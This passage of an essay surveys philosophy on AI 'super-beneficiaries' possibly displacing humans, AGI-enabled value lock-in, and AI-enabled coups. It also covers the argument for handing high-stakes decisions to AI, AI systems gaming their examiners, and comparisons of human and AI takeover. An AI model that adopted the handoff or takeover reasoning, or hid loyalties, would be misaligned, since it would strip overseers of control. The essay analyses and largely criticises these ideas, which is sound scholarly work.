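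Shiller allows for a right to reproductive autonomy, but that right does not follow from his principle about benefiting future generations. Someone who accepted the principle and no rights might prefer to wait for volunteers, but would have no firm objection if a government resorted to compulsion.

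## From 2020: Theories of value tested on beings happier than humans

Shiller's artificial successors only had to live better than humans, and the examples so far gave them lives at 90 against our 50. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that the difference could be far larger. They think that engineers may one day be able to build something like Nozick's utility monster, though they consider that name offensive and say "super-beneficiary" instead. They list nine ways in which a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, could get more well-being from the same resources than a human does:

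- **Reproduction:** people can copy software very quickly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a lifetime.
- **Cost of living:** a digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine.
- **Speed:** computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year.
- **More frequent pleasure:** it could enjoy itself most of the time, without getting bored.
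- **More intense pleasure:** it might feel kinds of bliss that no human brain can produce.
- **Cheap preferences:** it might want only things that are easy to supply, such as for someone to press a red button.
- **Strong preferences:** it might want things more intensely than humans do.
- **Other goods:** it could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements, which some philosophers think are good for us however they feel.
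- **Size:** a much larger or smaller mind than ours might be more efficient, and it would be a coincidence if human size were the best.

The case that designed beings could feel more intense pleasure than humans relies on evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and a designer could correct the imbalance. Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because we usually measure how much someone wants a thing against the other things they want. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, also notes that some philosophers doubt that living through more subjective years in the same period gives a being more well-being.

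A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the list doesn't distinguish between two cases. One digital mind might benefit from resources more than any human could, or a billion ordinary digital minds might outweigh us by their numbers. The difference matters to contractualists, who compare individuals' objections one at a time, though utilitarians can ignore it. A mind that would lose a thousand subjective years has a stronger objection than a human does, while each of a billion minds with ordinary lives has only an ordinary objection.

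Many experts surveyed for Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that super-beneficiaries would appear within ten years of the first digital mind. They expected the engineering to be difficult and saw little commercial reason to attempt it. But companies have commercial reasons to want workers that are fast, cheap to run and easy to copy. If such workers turned out to have experiences, their makers would have created super-beneficiaries without trying to.

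### A very small share for humans

If super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- A: humans get all the resources.
- B: super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would create so much wealth. Both sides would therefore be sensible to agree on C in advance, especially as neither can be sure which moral theory is right.

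The bargain depends on that growth. At present, 0.01% of the Earth's land would give each of eight billion people less than two square metres, so C would be a terrible way to divide the farmland that the thirty thousand want now, though it might be a good way to divide a galaxy. For humans to be no poorer than today with a 0.01% share, total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold. That would take about 310 years at 3% a year, or a little over 13 years if resources doubled annually.

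It would also be hard to make the bargain last. Humans would be outnumbered and outpaced by minds that could gain by breaking it, and a committed total utilitarian among them would still prefer B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the agreement and to pass that wish on to their successors. They acknowledge that designing people to consent seems objectionable, but reply that a digital mind has no natural preferences, so its programmer has to give it some. This would be a weak justification for building contented slaves, but it is more persuasive here because the digital minds would keep 99.99% of everything.

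### Ten for one

Shulman and Bostrom offer C as a compromise between moral theories. Hong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, wants a single theory that would recommend keeping some humans. He makes this harder by assuming that only well-being has value and that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. He thinks there may well be other reasons to keep humanity, such as those Cohen and Scheffler gave, but he would like people who reject those reasons to be on "Team Humanity" too, because anyone who believed that replacing us was a duty might be dangerous.

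Hong supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being, so the same resources would produce 1,000 times as much well-being. Under a principle he calls beneficent replacement, replacing a happy human in any population with ten of these beings results in a better population.

Anyone who accepts this principle has to prefer a world without humans. Suppose a future population would contain 100 humans. Replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries makes the population better, and so does each further replacement. After 100 replacements, the population contains 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, this last one is better than all the others.

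Hong shows that the principle holds under most familiar theories. On the scale used earlier, a happy human is at 50 and each super-beneficiary is at 5,000.

- **Total view:** the first replacement raises the total from 5,000 to 54,950.
- **Average view:** the same replacement raises the average from 50 to about 504.
- **Prioritarianism:** this is the view that well-being counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. One way to apply it is to add up the square roots of everyone's well-being. The human then contributes about 7 and the ten newcomers contribute about 707.
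- **Critical-level views:** these subtract a fixed amount for each person, so that adding someone improves the world only if their life is good enough. The replacement is still an improvement unless that amount is more than 5,550. Even a super-beneficiary's life would then make the world worse, and it would be best if nobody existed.

Prioritarianism doesn't protect humans from replacement, even though we would be much worse off than super-beneficiaries. If both groups exist, it favours us, because an extra unit of well-being counts for more in a human life than in a super-beneficiary's. But replacement leaves no badly-off humans to give priority to. Capping the value of a life at the human maximum doesn't protect us either, because ten lives at the cap are still worth more than one.

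Person-affecting views look more promising. On a weak version, an outcome is better in one important respect only if it is better for someone, but it may be better overall for other reasons. Depletion in Parfit's example can therefore be judged worse, since conservation leads to higher total and average welfare. But replacement also raises both, so the weak version does not rule it out.

A strong version, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for someone, does reject beneficent replacement, but it no longer gives grounds for condemning depletion. It also implies that the populations before and after a replacement can't be equally good. If they were, and one of the newcomers then became even happier, the population would be better than it was just after the replacement, and so better than the original. But nobody would be better off than in the original population, which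 contradicts the view. The two populations must therefore be incomparable, so the view gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries in place of future humans, but no reason to create the humans either.

### Fairness between groups

Hong's solution is to apply prioritarianism to groups. He mentions a choice between keeping a habitat for 100 polar bears, who would each get 5 units of well-being a year, and building a shopping mall that would give 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would think it wrong to eliminate the bears for it. Hong suggests that this is because polar bears as a group have so little. His formula for the value of a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is:

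value = *g*(humans' total well-being) + *g*(super-beneficiaries' total well-being)

The function *g* rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of well-being adds less value when a group already has a lot. Suppose *g* is the square root, humans get *x*% of resources, and super-beneficiaries get the rest and use it 1,000 times as efficiently. We then want the largest possible value of

√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*))

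At the best division, a little more would add the same value whichever group received it. This happens when 1/√*x* = √1,000/√(100 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives 100 − *x* = 1,000*x*, so *x* is 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

If *g* is a logarithm, humans get half. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the newcomers' efficiency only adds a constant, which makes no difference to which division is best. Hong gives the results for the square root and the logarithm, but the same method works for other functions that flatten out:

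| Function *g* | Humans' share if the others are 1,000 times as efficient | Humans' share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (the total view) | 0% | 0% |
| Square root of *w* | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root of *w* | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Logarithm of *w* | 50% | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 96.9% | 99.0% |

So the theory can give humans almost nothing or almost everything, depending on a function that Hong leaves open. He used the square root because it is simple. Someone could choose the function by deciding how much humans ought to get and working backwards. This can be legitimate, since philosophers often adjust a theory to fit their judgements about particular cases, and Hong defends doing so when deciding which groups count. But the adjusted theory can't be evidence for the judgement it was adjusted to fit. A super-beneficiary who thought that humans deserved 0.1% could choose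 the square root with as much justification as a human who chose the logarithm. The judgement that humanity should survive doesn't settle which function to choose, because it is compatible with every row of the table except the first.

### Who belongs to which group?

The results also depend on how we divide beings into groups. If each being is its own group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all beings belong to a single group, it becomes the total view. Both imply that we should be replaced. Hong suggests that a grouping matters if it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries would. He rules out contrived groups, such as people exactly as well off as Bob, arguing that nobody sincerely thinks such a group deserves priority.

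But many kinds of super-beneficiary may exist without any contrivance. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If *g* is a logarithm and each kind counts as a separate group, 99 kinds of super-beneficiary would leave humans with 1%. Unenhanced humans are protected from the thirty thousand only if the unenhanced count as a separate group. If all humans are one group, Hong's theory would give the whole human share to whichever humans turned it into the most well-being.

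Hong also has to avoid the conclusion that dividing a society into groups improves the world. Suppose a society with a total of 1,000 oppresses its bald members slightly, so that they become a separate group. With the square root, the value rises from about 32 to about 45, which is absurd. He therefore treats worlds containing different groups as incomparable. Creating the first super-beneficiaries then makes the world neither better nor worse, so we have no duty to do it. Once they exist, however, a future in which humans survive alongside them can be better than one in which humans die out. Hong admits the awkward consequence that oppressing bald people until they become a separate group no longer makes the world worse.

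Hong's theory also has a problem once the first super-beneficiary exists, because it gives priority to the group with less total well-being, which at first would be the super-beneficiaries. Eight billion people with a well-being of 50 each have the same total as 80 million super-beneficiaries at 5,000. Until there were that many super-beneficiaries, they would be both the disadvantaged group and the more efficient one, so humans would have two reasons to give things up for them. A company that created one by accident could therefore leave everyone else with a duty to help create millions more.

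Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, values variety among lives instead of fairness between groups. MacAskill points out that nearly every existing theory implies that we should fill the universe with copies of whichever life is best, because these theories consider only how well off people are. In a later reply to comments, he explains that on the new view each near-duplicate of an existing life adds less value than the last. This would make a universe of identical blissful minds much less attractive. But the view favours humans only as a source of variety, and super-beneficiaries might be able to live in far more varied ways than we can.

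### Valuing what is connected to us

These theories all try to judge the world impartially. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that this is the mistake. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each agent should care about others in proportion to how much of the agent's own identity they carry, such as shared memories, values and projects. The value of an outcome for an agent *u* is:

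*S*(*u*) = the sum, over every being *i*, of *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w* is a being's well-being and *c* is its connection to *u*, from 0 to 1. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. Hendrycks prefers something in between. He divides the credit for each piece of information equally among those who carry it, so if four people share a memory, each gets a quarter of the credit. A history you share only with your wife therefore connects you to her more closely than a shared language connects you to each of its billion speakers.

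The agent can also be a community. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. A utilitarian might have to say yes, but the mayor's job is to look after Chicago, and the supercomputer has no connection to the city.

Hendrycks argues that this approach also prevents replacement. Suppose people at 50 consider admitting a vast number of AI systems at 1, which share only a generic 10% of the community's pattern, such as its language and general knowledge. All the connections add up to 1, so the community's value starts at 50. The newcomers would account for nearly all of the generic part, and the value would fall to about 45. Admitting more of them would hardly lower it further, because they would only divide the same 10% into smaller shares.

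But this calculation assumes that the newcomers are less happy than we are. If they are at 5,000, the value rises to about 545. Without humans it would be 500, which is still ten times what it was before the newcomers arrived, so the formula ranks keeping humans higher. But if taking our land and energy would raise each newcomer to 5,600, the value without humans would be 560, and the formula would rank getting rid of us higher.

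Hendrycks could reply that a machine which only feels bliss shares nothing with us, so its well-being is multiplied by zero and doesn't count. But in this example, newcomers at 5,000 need to carry only a little over 1% of our pattern to outweigh us, and AI systems trained on human writing might easily carry that much. Hendrycks also offers an optional version that uses a logarithm to protect irreplaceable people. If death brings someone's well-being to 0, the logarithm falls to minus infinity, so no gain to others could justify it. However, he adds 1 to well-being before taking the logarithm so that the formula can handle suffering. Death then counts as 0 instead of minus infinity, so the protection is no longer absolute.

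### What happens to distant strangers

Eigenism could also make it too easy to neglect other humans. Hendrycks estimates the connections of a typical person, assuming that the person's AI companion can feel:

| | Connection |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| AI companion | 0.070 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |

On these figures, giving one unit of well-being to the AI companion counts for about 14 times as much as giving one unit to every foreign stranger. Hendrycks stresses that the numbers are only illustrative, but says their general shape matches everyday moral intuition. Most people care more about a spouse than about a stranger, but few would say that the family dog matters nearly as much as most of humanity.

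Hendrycks gives two replies. The first is that strangers have some weight as a group, so it can be rational to support a policy that costs you a little and helps millions of them. The second is that we have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from living in a society that disapproves of cruelty. This second reason works well among people who can make their disapproval felt, but it gives much less protection to remote peoples whom nobody else hears about, who have often been the victims of displacement. Hendrycks says shared race provides a negligible reason for concern, so he would reject Galton's ranking. But Galton's readers could still have used Hendrycks's weights to ignore the Africans whose land Galton wanted to give away.

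Shulman and Bostrom had noticed a similar difficulty with favouring humans on the grounds that we owe more to members of our own communities. People may soon have closer ties to AI assistants and colleagues than to humans on the other side of the world, so this principle could justify favouring the AIs over those humans.

### A duty not to create them

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, asks whether we should create such beings at all. She thinks that a Kantian would probably see no duty to do so, because Kantian duties are owed to those who exist or will exist anyway. A utilitarian might well see one. Conklin argues that even if there is such a duty, a stronger one overrides it:

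1. Climate change threatens humanity's survival, and a smaller population would reduce the threat.
2. People therefore have a duty to have fewer children, at least for a time.
3. Digital minds would need rare metals and a great deal of energy, and their hardware would wear out quickly.
4. Creating more and more of them would use up the materials they need to survive and make climate change worse, which would endanger them as well as us.
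5. So we have a similar duty not to create them.

This argument appeals to the super-beneficiaries' own interests, so a utilitarian can't dismiss it as prejudice in favour of humans. But it depends on current technology. Conklin doubts that recycling could keep up, and if she is wrong, or if the machines ran on clean energy, much of her case would fail. She also argues that even a stable population of digital minds would eventually run out of materials. That is a reason to plan for the shortage, but it isn't obviously a reason to create no digital minds, any more than the eventual death of the sun is a reason not to have children. Her argument is more convincing as a case for waiting than for never creating them.

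### Claims that property rights don't answer

Hong needs a theory that ranks a world with humans above one without them because he assumes that we must always bring about the best outcome. People who reject that assumption can accept beneficent replacement and still deny that anyone may carry it out. As Shulman and Bostrom note, many theories treat giving away your own possessions as more than duty requires, and forbid taking other people's. Under these theories, it would be wrong for an engineer to steal your farm and turn it into a home for ten blissful minds, even though most of the rankings above would count the result as an improvement.

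However, super-beneficiaries might not need to steal anything. Imagine a country of 100 million people that spends a trillion dollars a year on a basic income of $10,000 each. If 9.9 billion digital minds become citizens with an equal claim, everyone gets $100. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a human would starve, even though the government has violated nobody's property rights and has treated all its citizens equally. Human property rights also don't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as those on other planets, and beings who could benefit more from those resources might have a better claim to them.

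Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying digital minds could be fair. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict the machine's use or require parents to set aside enough money for each child first. We could apply the same rule to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

### If nobody is there to benefit

All these arguments assume that the newcomers have well-being. Hong acknowledges that AI systems may not be capable of it but sets that doubt aside to consider the hardest case for humanity. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, though they mention theories on which a being's preferences could matter even if it felt nothing. If well-being requires experience, an unconscious machine gets none from any amount of resources.

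People may have to make decisions about digital minds before they know whether those minds feel anything. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they have feelings. He considers digital minds largely hypothetical for now, and says that current systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

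Doubt about consciousness changes Hong's results a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the apparent super-beneficiaries are conscious, and we maximize expected value. With the square root, humans' best share rises from 0.1% to about 91%. On the total view it stays at 0%, because a 1% chance of 1,000 times the well-being is still worth ten times what humans would get from the same resources. On the total view, the machines should therefore get everything, even with a 99% chance that they feel nothing. Someone who cares only about total well-being would do better to keep humans around while trying to find out, because humans could still be replaced later, and unconscious machines that had already replaced them would never notice the mistake.

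## From 2022: How a favoured group could fix its values for good

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses Mary I and Elizabeth I of England as examples of how often rulers try to make their values permanent. Mary burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass and later executed scores of Catholics. The two reigns also show how easily such an attempt could fail.

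Since 2022, several researchers have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let a group fix its values for good. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first published the argument that year, and it now appears as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). *AGI and Lock-in* claims that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It counts values as locked in once powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt any outside a narrow range, whether or not they still could.

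### What used to remove elites

Rulers die, and they can't determine exactly what their successors will believe. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Death may matter less elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have held power for only four more years.

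Software doesn't age, so an AI imitation of a ruler could outlast him. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Rulers who didn't want to live on in this way could design their successors instead. MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. The population of a future dictatorship might therefore sincerely admire the regime, which would then not need secret police.

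Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and farmers, who can strike, desert or join a rebellion. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI workers far more capable than today's could end this dependence. A head of state could replace officials and troops with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Established democracies would be at risk too, because they also rely on officials and soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

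Outsiders have ended many regimes that their own subjects could not. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries defeated it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by living better, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A world government would face neither threat. Even without a world government, if weapons came to favour defence heavily, each power might keep whatever it held at that point.

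New inventions also upset old arrangements, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread. This would stop if a civilisation had already discovered nearly everything there was to discover, or if one group was so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten its position.

### Keeping an institution to its purpose

Even if nobody overthrows an institution, it may drift from its founders' aims, as when judges reinterpret a constitution or a church revises its doctrine. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about embryo editing. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind that understood their values in detail and could answer such questions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

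The stored mind would have to stay accurate. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted over some period. If the institution keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. These figures assume the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

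It is harder to stop a working system's values from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to a tested state and asking a fresh copy of the original to judge any difficult case. If some line of thought still tended to change the system's values, a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid it, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

They are fairly confident that a dominant institution could preserve information and defeat its enemies. They are less sure that anyone can give AI the intended values and keep them stable, and they admit that nobody yet knows how. If people build powerful AI anyway and get this wrong, AI systems with values that nobody chose will probably end up in control. The paper also says much more about what is possible than about what anyone will do.

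MacAskill thinks people may well try, because they needn't secure permanent power all at once. A government that can protect itself for ten years can use that time to prepare for the next twenty, and use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. Five such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to 310 years. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The people involved may not think of themselves as tyrants. If they fear that fascists might one day take over, they could think it reckless not to make their own values permanent.

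### Setting the exam and marking it

Suppose the thirty thousand enhanced people had this technology. They would start by defining rationality, probably with tests on which they do well, much as Galton took income as a measure of worth. Next they would decide who had passed. Anyone who said the tests left out something important, such as affection, would usually have failed them, and the thirty thousand could dismiss the complaint as further evidence of poor reasoning before removing everyone who had failed.

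If the tests were wrong, each step would make the error harder to discover. Suppose people score higher for ignoring personal ties, and the enhanced have gradually bred affection out of their children. In a mixed society, an unenhanced neighbour might notice that the children seemed lonely. After the displacement, there would be no unenhanced neighbours to notice and no other children to compare them with.

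The approval of later generations would be very weak evidence that the founders had been right. Successors designed to share the founders' values would approve of what the founders had done, and so would a stored mind built to answer as the founders would have. MacAskill adds that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs. Members of a movement might then show their loyalty by making themselves unable to doubt it.

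Disagreement has been an important source of moral progress, because people who have to justify themselves sometimes find that they can't, but a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. MacAskill also mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and new ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a society that passes all its opinions on to its children may have stopped making moral progress.

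### Good reasoning and good aims

The thirty thousand might reply that people who reason so well are unlikely to have made such a mistake. But much of reasoning is working out how to achieve one's aims, which is just as useful to people with bad aims. A skilled poisoner may know the same chemistry as a skilled pharmacist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

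Suppose 60 groups in every 100 have good aims, and groups with bad aims are just as likely to pass a reasoning test. Then a group that passes still has a 60% chance of having good aims, so passing is no evidence about its aims. A demand to take over the planet might be evidence of bad aims. If 10% of the groups with good aims would make that demand, and 30% of those with bad aims, then 6 good groups and 12 bad ones would make it, and only a third of the groups making it would have good aims. These numbers are invented, but MacAskill gives a reason to expect a difference of this kind. He thinks people who end up as global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

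Better reasoners may still act wrongly, even if reason can discover moral truths and they know more of them. A bank manager who embezzles money usually knows that it is wrong, and being good at reasoning may help him think of an excuse.

### Acting now or waiting

A simple model shows what is at stake in acting before anyone can check. Suppose that displacing people now has a probability *p* of resting on the right values. Waiting raises the probability to *q*, because it allows time for argument and testing, but loses a fraction *d* of the value of a good outcome. If a future with the right values is worth 1 and a future with the wrong ones is worth 0, then acting now is worth *p* and waiting is worth *q*(1 − *d*). Waiting is better when

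*q*(1 − *d*) > *p*

With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.05, waiting is worth 0.76 and acting now is worth 0.60.

A loss of 5% may be far too high an estimate for successors who would last a long time. If they would last a million years, they would lose 0.01% of that time to a century's delay, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the values right from 60% to anything above 60.006%. Delay matters much more to someone loyal only to people alive today.

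A mistake could also be worse than nothing. The new rulers might create billions of digital workers who suffer, for example, and be sure that such workers feel nothing. If a mistake is worth −*m*, acting now is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*m* and waiting is worth *q*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *q*)*m*. With the same probabilities, the results are:

| Value of a mistake | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting is better if it loses less than |
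|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 25% |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 50% |
| −2 | −0.20 | 0.36 | 75% |
| −3 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 100% |

If a mistake is worth −2, acting now is worse on average than leaving the planet empty, even though acting is more likely than not to go well. At −3, waiting is better unless the delay loses the whole benefit of a good outcome.

The model leaves out the risk that someone worse will seize power during the wait. If that would reduce the value to 0, waiting is still better on the original figures as long as the chance of such a seizure is below about 21%.

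The model is much less useful if the group supplies its own numbers. Suppose the thirty thousand are 99% sure of their values. Waiting would be worth only 0.95 even if it made them completely certain, so they would act at once. If five groups with incompatible values were all this confident, at least four would be wrong, yet all five would conclude from the model that they should act. People outside the group therefore need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its own estimate of *p*.

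### The case for handing over

So far waiting has meant leaving humans in charge. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that this could make present errors permanent. The name is the pseudonym of a utilitarian blogger, who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every past society did terrible things that it considered acceptable, such as torturing prisoners and exploiting foreigners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.
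2. Most future beings will probably be digital, and humans may neglect their suffering as they now neglect the suffering of wild animals.
3. AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can train them to be good, whereas evolution was indifferent to morality. They could also be cleverer, and quick enough to deal with crises that develop faster than humans can think.
4. It isn't enough for humans to take advice from AI. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and they would resist most strongly the advice that went most against their habits.
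5. So once AI systems are good enough, they should make most of the high-stakes decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that getting the hard questions right matters enormously. If the total view is correct, the best future might resemble the vast population in the Repugnant Conclusion, which a critical-level view could rank as worse than nothing. The blogger guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future under human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best.

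The blogger also denies that human control would preserve human values. Over thousands of years, either we fix our values permanently or they drift. Fixing them would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on everyone who came later. If they drift, competition will favour whichever values spread most easily, and these may be neither ours nor good. So it would be better for values to change through careful moral reflection.

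This is a case for a particular kind of handoff. The AI systems would have to meet six conditions first:

- People have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals.
- They are good at philosophy, and sometimes reach conclusions that humans don't hold.
- They remain willing to revise their values.
- Their preferences are stable unless they find a good reason to change them.
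- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
- They have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

The blogger accepts that current systems are not coherent enough. Nobody would have to die or give up having children, and humans could keep the whole solar system while AI systems decided what to do with more distant resources.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the complaint that humans would lose their say by arguing that we already let elected representatives decide for us and don't let children vote. Denying political rights to digital minds might also disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. A human veto could make decisions worse, just as a beginner's veto would not improve Magnus Carlsen's chess.

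### Does more human control help?

If we replace displacing with handing over in the model, this argument amounts to denying that waiting raises *q*. If another century of human rule leaves the chance of the right values at 0.6, waiting is worth 0.57 and handing over now is worth 0.60. Any loss from delay would then be enough to favour handing over now. If human values drift for the worse, waiting lowers *q*, which strengthens the case for handing over.

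But the six conditions also require waiting, since people need time to test the systems. So Bentham's Bulldog accepts that waiting raises *q* at first, but denies that it keeps raising it. The evidence on this is mixed. People abolished legal slavery and gave women the vote without AI, and the blogger agrees that human decision-making has improved dramatically. But it may not improve quickly enough, because those reforms took centuries and the technology for lock-in might arrive within decades.

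The tests would also be least reliable on questions where AI would be right and humans are stubbornly wrong, which are the main reason for a handoff. Philosophers can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they already accept, but on these questions they would tend to mark correct answers as mistakes. A system that had learned to please its examiners might therefore score higher than an honest one. Testing whether a system can find real flaws in its examiners' arguments could reduce this problem but not remove it.

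The comparison with elected representatives is weak because voters can dismiss their representatives. The comparison with Carlsen's chess is better, but chess has agreed rules and everyone can see who won. If an AI system decided to fill a galaxy with lives barely worth living, people would disagree about whether it had made the right decision.

Another objection is that a handoff may be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human control could be irreversible too, and that humans have often kept harmful institutions for a very long time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human control is automatically safe, since a human elite with AGI could use every method of lock-in described above. But while power remains with many humans who die, disagree and need one another's work, the old checks still operate, and people can decide on a handoff later. After a handoff, humans could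 take power back only if the AI systems allowed it or someone had kept the means to force them.

None of this supports the thirty thousand's case, because the blogger would hand power to systems that had shown good character and openness to correction. The thirty thousand offer only superior reasoning, and they intend to remove the people who might correct them.

### Which takeover would be worse?

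A handoff is voluntary, but humans or AI systems might also seize power. Davidson (2025) compares human and AI takeovers in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough note, and leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

He starts from the premise that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He considered the AI systems of early 2025 nicer and more honest than most people. A human who seized the world also seems more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic, and might make disastrous blunders that a more competent AI would avoid.

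However, the AI systems that seized power would have worse values than the average AI system. Davidson explains this difficulty with a graph. To illustrate it with invented scores, suppose human values average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, AI values average 70 with a standard deviation of 40, and only those who score below 20 would seize power. If both follow a bell curve, the humans who seized power would average about 14 and the AI systems about 1. The AI systems that seized power would be worse than the humans who did, despite the higher AI average, because AI values would vary so much more.

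Davidson doubts that power-seeking depends so directly on bad values. An AI system might have good aims and still take over because its training had failed to teach it to respect the law and people's freedom, so a takeover would be weaker evidence about its aims. He also acknowledges, against his own view, that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and that a system that cared mainly about efficiency might waste much of the future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

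Even if Davidson is right, he has shown only which of two disasters would be worse. His comparison still weakens a common argument for a human elite, that its members would at least be human. If the thirty thousand took the planet by force, that would be a human takeover by people who had shown they were willing to carry one out.

### Safeguards and what they cost

If nobody can be sure whose values are right, it makes sense to keep mistakes correctable. **Reversibility** is the most direct way to do this. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process by which humans could take back control. A legal process would not be enough, because a right to dismiss the AI systems would be useless if no human remembered how to run a power station. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals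 and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires people to be able to change their goals, find out what is happening, decide what to do and intervene with enough power to succeed.

To be able to take power back from AI, people would have to keep training engineers, judges and soldiers they hardly ever needed, which would be expensive. Whoever had the means to take power back could also use them to stage a coup. Reversibility would let humans overturn good decisions too, such as one to protect digital minds. It is possible only while humans still exist, so a group that wants to replace them can't offer it as a safeguard.

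**Time limits** are less demanding. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement. They started negotiating a permanent one five years later, and it took effect four years after that. Making the first agreement temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

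But good laws would expire as well. If a law protecting unenhanced people had a 98% chance of renewal every 19 years, the chance of losing it within 190 years would be about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some basic rights may be worth making permanent, and that an institution could allow change only through approved methods, such as voting or moral reflection. The voters would have to be people the rulers hadn't designed, since otherwise the rulers could create their own majority.

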